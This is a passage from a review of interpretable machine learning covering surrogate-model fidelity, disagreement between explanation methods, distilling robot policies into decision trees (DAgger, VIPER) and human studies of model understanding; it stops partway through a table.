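A proxy can also match a network closely while missing what makes the network accurate. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a neural network to predict people's medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear surrogate to its predictions. The surrogate's R² against the network was 0.92. Against the true costs, the results were:

| Model | R² against true costs |
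|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.87 |
| Linear model trained on the true costs | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate trained on the network's predictions | 0.67 |

The surrogate missed only 8% of the variation in the network's predictions, but that 8% could contain everything the network had learned beyond a linear pattern. Reading the surrogate would not explain why the network beat a linear model.

The surrogate predictably did worse than the other linear model, because least squares finds the linear model with the smallest error on the true costs for the data it is fitted to. But the difference is oddly large. If both linear models were exact fits to the same data, the difference of 0.11 would mean that adding a linear correction to the network would raise its R² from 0.87 to 0.98. A well-trained network should not leave room for such an easy improvement, so the network may have been poorly trained,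 or the test data may have been unrepresentative.

Surrogates don't always predict worse than models trained on the true outcomes, as TREPAN's trees showed. An inaccurate surrogate can still explain the network well, but it is a poor guide to what drives insurance costs.

### Away from the training data

Eshbaugh also tested a surrogate on California house prices. The network's training data covered only homes in the middle 80% of the income range. The surrogate's R² against the network was about 0.65 both within that range and for the richest tenth, but 0.29 for the poorest tenth. A bank that measured fidelity only on typical applicants could miss a drop like this. However, R² also falls if the network's predictions vary less within a group, even if the surrogate's errors are no larger, so the bank should check the squared error too.

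The surrogate predicted prices better than the network did for the richest tenth, but worse within the training range. Fidelity was nearly the same in both cases, so one could not tell from it that the network had become less reliable.

Another problem is that many artificial test inputs may be impossible. Burger generated variants of people in an income dataset by adding random noise to five numerical columns. About 73% of the variants broke a physical constraint, usually by having a negative capital gain or loss. Preserving the correlations between columns did not help. Most people in the dataset have zero capital gains and losses, and noise makes each zero negative half the time, so about three-quarters of the variants have a negative value in at least one of the two columns. A fidelity score based on these variants would mostly describe how the model treats people who can't exist. Drawing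 samples from the 150 most similar real people avoided the problem, but this method can't test the model on anyone unlike the people in the data.

### Matching outputs and matching reasons

Suppose the bank's network refuses everyone with an income below $30,000. In the bank's records, income and rent rise together so closely that the proxy "refuse if rent is below $800" gives the same answer as the network for every applicant. The proxy's fidelity is 100%, overall and in every group. But a rejected applicant who relied on it for an explanation would wrongly conclude that moving to a more expensive flat would get them the loan.

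Only an applicant with a high income and a low rent, or the reverse, could reveal the difference. If the records contain no such applicant, the bank can invent one and query the network, but the result may not be good evidence of how the network treats real applicants.

Rudin argues that this problem affected ProPublica's well-known investigation of COMPAS, a risk score used in US courts. The news organisation fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so COMPAS might use only those two, in a non-linear way that the linear model partly captured through race. Rudin claims only that ProPublica's model could not show which inputs COMPAS used, not that COMPAS is fair.

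Burger's experiments suggest that fidelity is also a poor way to choose between competing explanations. For 250 people in the income data, he fitted local surrogates to a random forest, changing only how he drew the samples. He then recorded how often the most important feature changed, and how far each surrogate's output was from the forest's for 50 similar people:

| Sampling method | Most important feature changed | Squared error |
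|---|---|---|
| Original sample of similar real people | – | 0.0064 |
| New sample from the same people | 8.0% | 0.0064 |
| Original sample with every column shuffled | 20.4% | 0.0066 |
| LIME's own sampling method | 90.0% | 0.0172 |

Drawing a new sample changed the top feature for one person in 12, with no change in average fidelity. Shuffling the columns, which breaks the correlations between them, changed it for one in five. LIME's own method gave a different top feature 90% of the time, but it had a much larger error and differed from the other methods in several ways, so that figure does not measure how much LIME varies from run to run.

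### When explanation methods disagree

Different methods of explaining the same prediction may give different answers. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used such methods. Twenty-two almost always used several on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree.

Krishna and colleagues measured disagreement by comparing the features that each method ranked highest. Feature agreement is the share of top features that two lists have in common, and rank agreement is the share that also have the same position. If one method's top three are income, debts and credit history, and another's are debts, income and age, their feature agreement is two-thirds and their rank agreement is zero.

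One study compared LIME, SHAP and four gradient-based methods, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in each input. On text, rank agreement between methods was mostly below 0.1. On images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely about which patches mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but two of the gradient methods had a correlation of only 0.001 when ranking individual pixels. Methods disagreed more on a credit dataset with 20 features than on criminal-justice data with seven. Some agreement is inevitable with so few features, because any two lists of the top five out of seven must share at least three.

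Two explanation methods can disagree and both be correct. Suppose a model multiplies two numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and the case to explain is (2, 10). A small increase in *x*₁ raises the output by ten times that amount, while a small increase in *x*₂ raises it by only twice that amount, so a narrow local surrogate would rank *x*₁ first. SHAP, with a baseline of (1, 1), gives 5.5 to *x*₁ and 13.5 to *x*₂, because *x*₂ is much further from its baseline. The rankings differ because the surrogate measures the effect of small changes from the current value, while SHAP measures how much each input contributes to the difference from the baseline output.

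Practitioners don't seem to resolve disagreements between explanations on this basis. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. When asked how they handled disagreements in their own work, participants said in 86% of responses that they either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

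*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree about it more often. That would make the explanations less confusing, but the methods could still agree on a wrong explanation.

### Rudin's dilemma

Rudin's main objection to proxies is a dilemma. If a proxy copied the original model perfectly, a bank using the model could make its decisions with the proxy and wouldn't need the original. If the copy is imperfect, some explanations are wrong, and the bank can't trust any of them unless it knows which ones are wrong.

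Rudin's argument that a perfect copy makes the original model unnecessary assumes that people can read the copy, but the largest born-again trees that Vidal and colleagues built are too large to read. When the exact copy is small, Rudin is right that the forest is no longer needed, although it was needed to build the tree. Even an exact tree that is too large to read can give one patient a short, correct explanation.

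The second half is more convincing about reasons than about outputs. The bank has both models, so it can run every declined applicant through both, find the 40 on whom they disagree, and explain those refusals in some other way. But it can't use this check to find the applicants whom both models refuse for different reasons, like the one whose rent was supposedly too low.

Burger responds by measuring and reporting a proxy's errors instead of trying to certify the proxy as trustworthy. This suits an engineer who wants a rough picture of the model and can follow up anything suspicious. It is less useful to a rejected applicant, who needs a correct explanation of one decision and gains little from knowing that most explanations are correct. Rudin does not reject proxies entirely, but suggests calling them "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. That name fits the evidence on fidelity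 better, because a proxy can show how the network's decisions vary with income or debts without establishing which of these the network used.

### How large does a close copy have to be?

Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, proved a general result about how deep a decision tree must be to imitate a model that answers yes or no. A tree's depth is the largest number of questions on any path. The result depends on which simple questions the tree may ask, and assumes that these have a finite VC dimension, the measure of flexibility introduced earlier. For any model and any such set of questions, exactly one of the following is true:

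- For some distribution of inputs, no tree can get beyond a certain level of fidelity, however deep it is.
- Trees can get as close to the model as anyone likes on every distribution, but the depth needed for a given fidelity has no limit that holds across all distributions.
- One fixed depth is enough for every distribution and every level of fidelity short of 100%.

Suppose the model outputs "yes" for every point inside a circle. If the tree can test only a point's horizontal position, it can't distinguish points inside the circle from points directly above it, so the first case applies. If the tree can test which side of any straight line a point is on, it can approximate the circle with a polygon. But the closer the points are to the circle's edge, the more sides the polygon needs, which is the second case. If there are no points in a ring just outside the circle, a polygon whose edge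 lies within the ring separates all the points correctly. The same polygon works for every distribution that leaves the ring empty, which is the third case.

Surprisingly, no model falls between the last two cases. Suppose a tree needs at most ten questions for 99% fidelity on any distribution, at most 15 for 99.9%, and so on. Then some fixed number of questions is enough for all these levels. The proof uses an idea from boosting. Suppose that for every distribution, some tree of a certain depth does at least slightly better than guessing. A majority vote among a fixed number of such trees can then be right on every case in any finite sample. A single deeper tree, still of fixed depth, can reproduce the vote by asking all their questions in turn. If the sample is large enough, this tree also does well on the full distribution.

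A tree of fixed depth may still be far too large to be useful. With 20 yes-or-no features, a tree of depth 20 can test every feature and copy any model exactly. Every model with those features therefore belongs to the third case, but the tree could have more than a million leaves. Bressan and colleagues prove only that suitable trees exist, and do not establish how much data or computation it would take to find them.

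### The cost of an exact guarantee

Exact methods guarantee a faithful copy, but the copy may be large and hard to compute, as with some born-again trees. Vidal and colleagues think exact copies of neural networks are usually infeasible.

Shrinking a set of trees is easier than merging it into one. *Free Lunch in the Forest* (2024), which introduced the exact pruning method of Emine and colleagues, found that many trees in boosted models are unnecessary. It also suggested that a guarantee covering only plausible inputs might allow even smaller models.

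*PINE* (Yajima and Matsui, 2026) puts this suggestion into practice. Its method estimates how plausible each input is, then uses held-out data to set a cut-off. If the bank has 999 held-out applicants and wants the guarantee to cover 95% of future ones, the cut-off is the plausibility of the 950th most plausible applicant. The method then removes as many trees as it can without changing the prediction for any input above the cut-off. In a two-feature illustration, it reduced 30 trees to four, whereas exact pruning could reduce them only to 11. On 12 real datasets, it improved compression by up to 30%, and its predictions matched the original model's about as often as exact pruning's did.

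The 95% coverage is an average over all applicants and depends on future applicants resembling past ones. About 50 of the bank's 1,000 applicants would not be covered, and all 50 could be among the 100 whom the network declined.

Limiting the guarantee to plausible inputs also brings back the problem of correlated features. If income and rent always rise and fall together among plausible applicants, a copy could match the original on all of them while using rent in place of income. Matching the original on every possible input would rule this out, because the copy would have to respond to any change in income or rent exactly as the original does.

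## How well do proxies work for robots?

In simulations, decision trees can run simple robots about as well as the neural networks they imitate. On robots with many joints, trees often perform much worse or need thousands of branches. Tests on physical robots are rare.

### Why small errors grow

The bank's proxy can misjudge one applicant without affecting the next, but a robot's actions affect what it observes next, so one mistake can lead to another. This problem is called compounding error. Suppose an engineer trains a decision tree to imitate a network that keeps a car in the middle of its lane. The tree steers slightly wrong, and the car drifts towards the kerb. The car never drifted that far when the network was steering, so the tree's training data contain no examples of steering back, and the tree will probably make another mistake there.

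Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how large the damage can be. Suppose a run lasts *T* steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and *J* is the expected total cost. The state is what the robot observes at a given step, such as its position and speed. If the tree *g* disagrees with the network *f* on a share *ε* of the states that the network visits, then

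*J*(*g*) ≤ *J*(*f*) + *T*²*ε*

The tree would make about *Tε* mistakes on the network's own path. Each mistake could spoil all the remaining steps, of which there are at most *T*, so the total damage is at most about *T* × *Tε*. On some tasks the damage does grow this fast.

For example, suppose a robot is walking along a ledge, the tree chooses the right step 99.9% of the time, and any wrong step makes the robot fall. The table compares this with a task where each mistake spoils only one step:

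| Length of run | Expected steps lost if a mistake spoils one step | Expected steps lost on the ledge |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 |

Doubling the run from 100 to 200 steps nearly quadruples the loss on the ledge. The growth slows in longer runs only because the robot can't lose more steps than the run contains.

### DAgger

Ross and colleagues' solution is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". It trains the tree on the situations that the tree's own mistakes lead to:

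1. Run the network, and record each state and the action the network chose.
2. Fit a tree to these records.
3. Let the tree control the robot, and record the states it gets into.
4. Ask the network what it would have done in each of those states, and add its answers to the data.
5. Fit a new tree to all the data and go back to step 3. After a set number of rounds, keep the tree that did best.

In early rounds, the network can take some of the actions so that a poor tree doesn't fill the data with states a better tree would avoid.

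After enough rounds, at least one of the resulting policies satisfies

*J*(*g*) ≤ *J*(*f*) + *uTε* + a constant

Here *ε* is the error of the best available student on all the states collected, including those that earlier students reached. The factor *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the network takes over immediately afterwards. If the network can always bring the car back to the middle of the lane within a few steps, *u* is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to *T*. On the ledge, nothing can undo a wrong step, so *u* is about as large as *T* and the bound grows with *T*² again.

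The bound also requires that the number of rounds grow with *uT* and that the network can be queried on any state. The measure of the student's error must be strongly convex, a mathematical property that makes repeated refitting well behaved. Decision trees do not meet this condition, as Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) point out in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, so DAgger's guarantee does not cover trees. If no small tree can imitate the network well, *ε* will be large however many rounds there are.

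Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game with a track that floats in space. The teacher was a person, and the student was a weighted sum of the colours in a shrunken image of the screen. When the student learned only from the person's laps, more laps did not help, because they were similar and contained few recoveries from mistakes. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the student no longer fell off the track.

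### VIPER

DAgger counts every disagreement equally, but some matter far more than others. Bastani and colleagues illustrate this with a corridor-like example. The network goes left until it reaches a certain door, then goes through it to collect a large reward. A policy that always goes left agrees with the network at every step except the door but earns nothing, while one that always goes right disagrees at almost every step but earns a reward nearly as large at the other end.

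Their algorithm, VIPER, therefore concentrates on the states where a wrong action would cost most. It uses *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total reward the robot can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows the network. *V*(*s*) is the total if the robot follows the network from the start. VIPER goes through the same rounds as DAgger, but before fitting each tree, it draws a new training set from the data. The chance of drawing a state is proportional to

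*w*(*s*) = *V*(*s*) − the lowest *Q*(*s*, *a*) of any action

Suppose a cart has to keep a pole balanced on it. When the pole is upright and still, the network's choice might lead to 200 more steps of balance and the wrong push to 198, so the weight is the difference, 2. When the pole is tipping over, the network's choice might lead to 190 more steps and the wrong push to 10, so the weight is 180. The second state is therefore 90 times as likely to enter the training set, so the tree will use its limited number of questions mainly to get such states right.

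The weight VIPER gives a state depends only on the worst action there, so it penalises a slightly inferior action as heavily as a disastrous one. *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (2021) describes a method that builds the tree to maximise total reward instead of agreement with the network. The paper reports higher reward and closer agreement with the network.

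Bastani and colleagues tested VIPER on simulated tasks. The return is the total reward in a run, and the node counts include leaves:

| Task | Network's return | Tree's return | Nodes in tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 200 | 200 | 3 |
| Simplified Pong | 250 | 250 | 31 |
| Atari Pong | 21 | 21 | 769 |
| Half-cheetah (a running robot) | 4,189 | 4,014 | 9,757 |

A decision tree with a single question was enough to balance the pole. On Atari Pong, DAgger without VIPER's weights needed 7,967 nodes for a perfect score of 21, about ten times as many as VIPER. For a score of 20, VIPER needed only 127 nodes and DAgger 3,459. However, the Pong trees received the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle as numbers, so they did not have to interpret the screen. According to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), VIPER's trees are larger than they need to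 be for their performance.

VIPER was designed mainly to produce policies that software can check. The tree for simplified Pong had a perfect score in 50 test runs, but a checking program found that it could lose when the ball started near the edge of the screen. The original network did not fail in that case. Bastani and colleagues added one question at the top of the tree and proved that the repaired tree never loses. The proof does not cover the network, which could have other flaws.

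Rule extraction can also work on policies. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024) turns a trained policy into if-then rules using ECLAIRE, which extracts rules from each layer of a network.

### How much performance do small policies lose?

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, trained about 40,000 small policies to imitate existing networks. The policies were linear rules, decision trees, oblique trees (which test a weighted sum of readings at each split) and very small neural networks. Size settings for both kinds of tree ranged from 4 to 128 nodes. The tasks were eight simple control problems, four simulated robots and four Atari games. Training only on the networks' own runs worked worse than DAgger on both the simple control problems and the robots.

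The small policies almost always matched the networks on the simple problems, but on average they did worse on the robots and Atari games, even with the best training method. Some fairly readable policies solved HalfCheetah, another version of the running robot, but the benchmark counted any return above 3,000 as a solution, and a network can score nearly 9,000. No small policy solved Seaquest, an Atari game with 180 numbers in its state.

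Kohler and colleagues measured the readability of policies without human readers. They rewrote each policy as a plain Python program, with every calculation written out, then measured how long the program took to choose an action and how many bytes it took up. Trees were fast because each decision uses only one path. A small neural network could take up fewer bytes than a tree with a similar number of parameters. No type of policy had the best balance of readability and performance on every task. A tree was best on Pong, and a small network was best on LunarLander, where the policy has to land a spacecraft.

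Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, allowed larger trees, with up to 1,024 leaves and therefore up to 1,023 questions. The table gives their results, along with the number of readings and actions that Kohler and colleagues list for each task. Scores closer to zero are better where they are negative:

| Task | Readings | Action | Network's return | Tree's return |
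|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | One of 2 | 500 | 488 |
| MountainCar | 2 | One of 3 | −101 | −102 |
| Acrobot | 6 | One of 3 | −84 | −86 |
| LunarLander | 8 | One of 4 | 149 | 233 |
| MountainCar, continuous | 2 | 1 number | 94 | 94 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 1 number | −174 | −207 |
| LunarLander, continuous | 8 | 2 numbers | 262 | 236 |
| Swimmer | 8 | 2 numbers | 355 | 355 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 6 numbers | 8,898 | 5,023 |
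| Walker2d | 17 | 6 numbers | 3,917 | 1,815 |

Most trees did about as well as their networks, and one did much better. But the HalfCheetah tree kept only 56% of its network's return, and the Walker2d tree kept 46%. The Walker2d tree was also less consistent, with a standard deviation of 1,061 compared with the network's 401.

Ringer and Tokic then made the trees smaller. Their method counts how often the policy reaches each part of the tree, removes the least-used parts, and runs the tree again. It keeps the change only if the return has not fallen too far. The check matters because a rarely used branch may stop the robot from crashing.

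A tree with only six leaves was enough for CartPole. On the continuous version of LunarLander, the return fell from 236 with 1,024 leaves to 138 with 116, but was 206 with 32 leaves. The standard deviations of these returns ranged from about 90 to 165, so the higher return with 32 leaves than with 116 may be partly luck.

### Why robots with many joints are harder to imitate

The trees for Swimmer and continuous MountainCar lost no performance, so continuous actions alone do not make imitation difficult. The difficulty seems to come from having many joints and sensor readings.

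Each leaf of an ordinary decision tree gives one fixed action. With two joints, 1,024 leaves can cover every combination of 32 force levels per joint. With six joints, they can cover only three levels per joint, because four would require 4⁶, or 4,096, leaves. A running robot needs only some of these combinations because its joints move in a repeating pattern, but it still has to adjust several joints at once as its balance changes.

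The tree also has to identify the robot's state. A balanced tree with 1,024 leaves makes only ten comparisons per decision, so it can't use all 17 readings from HalfCheetah or Walker2d at once. A network can combine all of them in a weighted sum, which an ordinary tree can only approximate in steps. The resulting errors can compound. In Walker2d, the robot earns a reward for every step it stays upright, so it loses a lot of reward if it falls early.

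Ringer and Tokic also suspect that the limit on leaves caused the losses. VIPER's half-cheetah tree supports this, because it had nearly 4,900 leaves and kept 96% of its network's return. But that network earned less than half the return of Ringer and Tokic's network, so it may have been easier to imitate. Ringer and Tokic describe training their trees on data that the network generated and don't mention DAgger's later rounds, so compounding error could have caused some of the loss.

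Other readable models can vary their outputs more smoothly. In one of Bastani and colleagues' tests, a tree with a single question balanced the pole by using a weighted sum in each leaf instead of a fixed action. In *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Policies for Interpretable Robot Locomotion*, Acero and Li (2024) used boosted trees, EBMs and mathematical formulas to imitate networks that made a robot walk, trot, bound and pace. With a version of DAgger, this took ten minutes of simulated movement per gait, whereas the original networks had trained on 205 hours of simulated experience.

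### When smooth forces become switching

A decision tree can match a network's return and still move the robot very differently. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) trained a network to balance a simulated pole by applying any force between −3 and 3, then imitated it with a tree that checks at most seven conditions per decision.

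Instead of using DAgger, they added random noise to the network's actions while collecting data, so that the data included recoveries from near-falls. They also gave the tree an extra input:

urgency = angle of the pole + *K* × speed at which the angle is changing

where *K* is a constant. A pole that leans slightly but is falling fast is more urgent than one that leans further but is swinging back. An ordinary tree needs many questions to capture this relationship, but with the extra input it needs only one.

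The tree kept the pole up for the full 1,000 steps in all 50 simulated test runs, as the network did, but the network applied small, smooth forces and held the pole almost still. The tree could apply only a limited set of forces, so it switched rapidly between opposite pushes, and the pole swung back and forth. The return did not reflect this difference because the reward depended only on keeping the pole up. Al-Tamari and Kadour warn that the switching could wear out a physical machine and suggest smoothing the tree's output.

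They report a strong correlation between the tree's forces and the network's, but give no figure. Their stability figures are also inconsistent. They say the pole swung about 0.5 radians either way, although a run ends if it leans by more than 0.209 radians. They describe the result as mathematical proof of stability, but 50 successful runs are only evidence of it. In Bastani and colleagues' test, both the network and the tree balanced the pole perfectly, but neither was stable in the strict sense, because neither brought it to rest. To get a tree they could prove stable, even if only for small disturbances, they had to imitate a conventional controller instead of the network.

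### Running the robot or explaining the network

A tree that controls the robot doesn't need to be faithful to the network it learned from. If the network stays in control and the tree only explains it, the tree has to be faithful, but its mistakes can't compound because they no longer affect how the robot moves. A tree's return is a poor measure of how faithful it is. Ringer and Tokic's LunarLander tree scored 233 and its network only 149, so the two must often have behaved differently.

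The two uses may also need different training data. DAgger adds states that are reached only through the tree's mistakes. A tree that will be in control needs training on these states, but a tree that only explains the network may waste leaves on them.

*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) used decision trees to check networks without replacing them. The networks controlled simulated drones that exchanged messages while searching a 20-by-20 grid for three targets. For a team of five drones, each tree had a depth of 15 and about 1,800 internal nodes (questions), and agreed with the network on 97.9% of held-out examples. This fidelity depended on inputs that Farooq and Iqbal designed, such as the distance to the nearest target. With only the drones' raw observations, it was 78.2%.

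Software then calculated from the trees how likely various events were. Farooq and Iqbal compared some of these results with 10,000 simulated episodes in which the networks were in control:

| Event | Calculated from the trees | Measured with the networks |
|---|---|---|
| Two drones collide | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| A drone crosses the boundary | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Drones always keep a safe distance | 97.2% | 97.8% |
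| Drones capture all three targets | 43.8% | 48.2% |

The tree and the network had similar safety results, perhaps because only 7% of their disagreements occurred when another drone was very near. But these results come from simulation and don't guarantee safety. Farooq and Iqbal's theoretical guarantee adds the 2.1% disagreement rate to the risk for each of the 200 steps in an episode. This gives an upper limit of about 420%, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 100%.

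They also underestimate another possible error. For seven drones, they calculate a collision risk of 0.41%, with a worst-case error of 1.68 percentage points from the way they model neighbouring drones. They write that the risk would still be well below their limit of 1%, but adding the worst-case error would raise it to about 2.1%.

A person could follow one of these trees through a single decision, since no path has more than 15 questions. But five drones acting for 200 steps could require 15,000 answers, and few people could understand a drone's overall strategy by reading 1,800 questions. Reducing the depth to 10 lowered fidelity to 91.2%, and a tree of that depth can still have up to 1,023 questions. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes a similar point about VIPER's deep trees, saying that people can always find the rules behind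 an action but can't do the tree's calculations themselves.

Farooq and Iqbal intend the full trees mainly for software. For human auditors, they suggest extracting the 8 to 15 nodes that lead to likely collisions. This extract is small enough to read, but it covers only a small part of the drone's behaviour.

Another way to make a large tree useful is to show people only the path for the current action. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, trained a tree with DAgger and used a language model to turn each path into an ordinary sentence. They tested this on simulated rescue robots that either explored every room first or cleared rubble as soon as they found it. Some moves fitted both strategies. When a robot that explored first made such a move, GPT-4 identified its strategy in 18 of 20 cases when given the tree's path. With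 only examples of the robot's past behaviour, GPT-4 never identified the strategy, because its answers relied on the assumption that a rescue robot would clear rubble.

The robots followed hand-written strategies, so Zhang and colleagues could check the explanations against the truth. However, a tree can probably imitate such a strategy more easily than it can imitate a neural network. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees that the explanations match how the robots make their decisions.

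### Physical robots

All of the robots described so far were simulated. Engelhardt, Meinen and colleagues (2024), in *Putting the Iterative Training of Decision Trees to the Test*, used a real cart on a 1.5-metre track, with a metal rod almost a metre long hanging from it. The cart had to swing the rod up and then balance it by moving left or right. Real equipment has delays, sensor noise and wear that simulations often leave out.

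The opaque model was a neural network with 4,675 parameters, which had also trained on the real cart. Engelhardt and colleagues trained oblique trees to imitate it, using a method much like DAgger. They kept only the first 350 steps of each 1,000-step run. With full runs, most of the data showed the rod already upright, and the trees failed to learn how to swing it up.

Trees trained only on the network's own runs rarely got the rod upright. After seven rounds of additional data, the best tree averaged a return of 7,595 over five runs, compared with the network's 7,139 over 100. These results are good evidence that a tree can run a simple physical machine and that compounding error is a problem outside simulations. They do not establish that the tree was better than the network. Engelhardt and colleagues chose it from about 100 trees by its score on those same five runs, so luck probably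 raised its score.

The tree was also hard to read. It had 497 questions, each comparing a weighted sum of the readings with a threshold. It had 36% fewer parameters than the network, but still had about 3,000. Engelhardt and colleagues expected that simpler trees could work, but had not yet looked for them.

DAgger is harder to use on physical robots because partly trained trees have to control them. A full run on the cart took 100 seconds, followed by a 90-second pause, so testing ten trees five times each in each of ten rounds could take about 26 hours. A falling rod does little harm, but letting a partly trained tree drive a car on a public road would be dangerous.

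### Driving and vision-language-action models

Ross and colleagues tested driving only in a video game, and their policy learned from a person instead of explaining a network. Al-Tamari and Kadour suggest that a car could use a neural network to recognise its surroundings and a tree as a "safety layer" for planning its path. An auditor could then see why the car braked or swerved. They have not tested this, even in simulation. The tree would also depend on what the network recognised, so if the car mistook a pedestrian for a shadow, the tree couldn't explain why.

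Many newer robots use vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *ActDistill* (2025) describes a typical output as a list of numbers that set the position of the robot's hand and whether it is open. The paper also trains a student model to imitate such a network, but to reduce computation, not to be readable. An ordinary decision tree is badly suited to imitating these models because their inputs include raw images.

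Researchers have mostly tried to make these models more understandable in other ways. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) surveys several approaches. Some models write out their reasoning step by step, and a user can correct it. GraSP-VLA turns the image into symbols and uses them to plan. DIARC-OpenVLA leaves the model unchanged and trains simple linear models to translate its internal activity into symbols that a person can monitor. None of these approaches produces a tree or set of rules that imitates the whole model.

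Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, examined the networks directly. They found patterns of internal activity that corresponded to ideas such as speed and direction, and changed the robot's behaviour by altering them. They did this with one model in simulation and another on a physical robot arm. Because they altered the model itself, the results are direct evidence of what those patterns do, but they don't fully explain how the model arrives at an action. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) still describes these models as largely a black box, with only a handful of studies of their internal workings.

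## Do people understand interpretable models and proxy explanations better?

People can predict a very small model's output better if they can see how it works. There is much less evidence that seeing a larger model, or a proxy for an opaque one, improves people's understanding or their decisions.

### Why size does not measure understanding

Measures of size, such as the depth of a tree or the number of features, are only guesses about what people will understand. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim tested both measures with 340 people in *Rules or Weights?* (2026). Participants did about as well with trees of depth three as with trees of depth two, and about as well with weighted sums of six features as with sums of three. Size was a poor guide within this range, though a tree with 1,000 leaves would presumably be harder.

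Counts also don't measure whether people know what the features mean. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Explanations*, give the example of a loan refused because the applicant's "character" was too low. That explanation is short but useless to anyone who doesn't know what "character" measures. The researchers asked people to rate how well they understood each feature in two datasets. They then took the ten features most useful for prediction and kept the five that people understood best. The models remained accurate, but nobody has yet tested whether people understand the resulting explanations better.

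Experimenters can test understanding directly by asking people to predict a model's output, change an input so that the output reverses, or name the features that mattered. They can also check whether people follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Someone may do well on one of these tasks and badly on another.

### School staff and property workers

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, recruited 168 people who worked in schools and 168 who worked in real estate. The school staff saw models that predicted which Portuguese students would fail their final year, so that a school could offer them tutoring. The real estate workers saw models that predicted whether a house in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000, to help a tax office decide which houses to inspect.

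Each participant saw one interpretable model and one opaque model, in random order. The interpretable model was either a decision tree with its diagram or a linear regression with its formula. The opaque model was a random forest, with or without a SHAP chart. For each model, participants predicted the output for one student or house. They then saw another case with the model's output and named the feature most important to the model overall. Finally, they rated how well they understood the model and how confusing it was.

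Neither task showed a significant difference between the interpretable and opaque models. The p-value for predicting the output was 0.30 in both surveys, and the p-values for naming the feature were 0.09 and 0.11, all above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. Participants in both surveys found the interpretable models significantly more confusing, and the property workers also felt they understood them less well. Bell and colleagues write in their discussion that none of the four measures differed, but their statistics contradict this.

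Individual models did differ. Participants had the most trouble naming the most important feature when they saw the decision tree. These are the property workers' answers:

| Model | Living area | Area above ground | House grade | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 30 | 24 | 20 | 2 |
| Linear regression | 5 | 3 | 71 | 5 |
| Random forest | 12 | 2 | 45 | 13 |
| Random forest with SHAP | 9 | 0 | 75 | 4 |

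At least 46 of the 76 people who saw the tree chose the wrong feature, whichever answer was right. Bell and colleagues found that many had picked the feature at the root of the tree, or one at the bottom, although the instructions had explained which features were important. Choosing the root is an understandable mistake because it is the first question, but another feature may matter more overall if the tree uses it in several branches.

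Every participant in the study saw how important each feature was to the model overall, so the results do not show that people understand opaque models without help. Anyone who remembered the feature importances could name the top feature without understanding anything else about the model. The study therefore tested whether a diagram, formula or SHAP chart adds anything to a list of important features, and for these tasks it often didn't.

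The lack of a significant difference is also fairly weak evidence that the models were equally easy to understand. Each participant answered only one question of each kind per model, which gave 160 answers for each group in each survey, so the study could easily have missed a difference of several percentage points. The feature question was also confusing, because participants saw a particular student or house but were asked about the model as a whole. Their answers had no consequences for a real student or house, and they spent only about nine or ten minutes on the survey.

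Bell and colleagues blame information overload for some of the results. People who said they were confused did worse at predicting outputs, except with the plain random forest. But the extra information may not have caused their mistakes, since people who found the task hard for any reason would probably also say they were confused.

They also suggest that opaque models may be both the most accurate and the easiest to understand. However, on the accuracy measure they considered most relevant to policy, the random forests in the surveys only tied with the better of the two interpretable models. XGBoost was the opaque model that did better, but no participant saw it.

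### Seeing a model's formula

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes four experiments in which 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments, most of them with help from a linear regression. The researchers kept the model's predictions the same and changed only what participants saw. The model used either two features or eight, and participants either saw its formula or didn't.

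The two-feature formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. People who saw it were the best at guessing what the model would predict. Those who saw the eight-feature formula were the worst, behind even people who saw no formula.

Understanding the two-feature model did not make people use it better. On typical apartments, people who saw the two-feature model with its formula followed the model no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model without its formula. Following it more closely would have helped, since the model's estimates were more accurate than people's own.

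The experimenters also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high, because it added the full amount for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. The experiments tested whether people would correct this:

| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Effect of seeing the formula |
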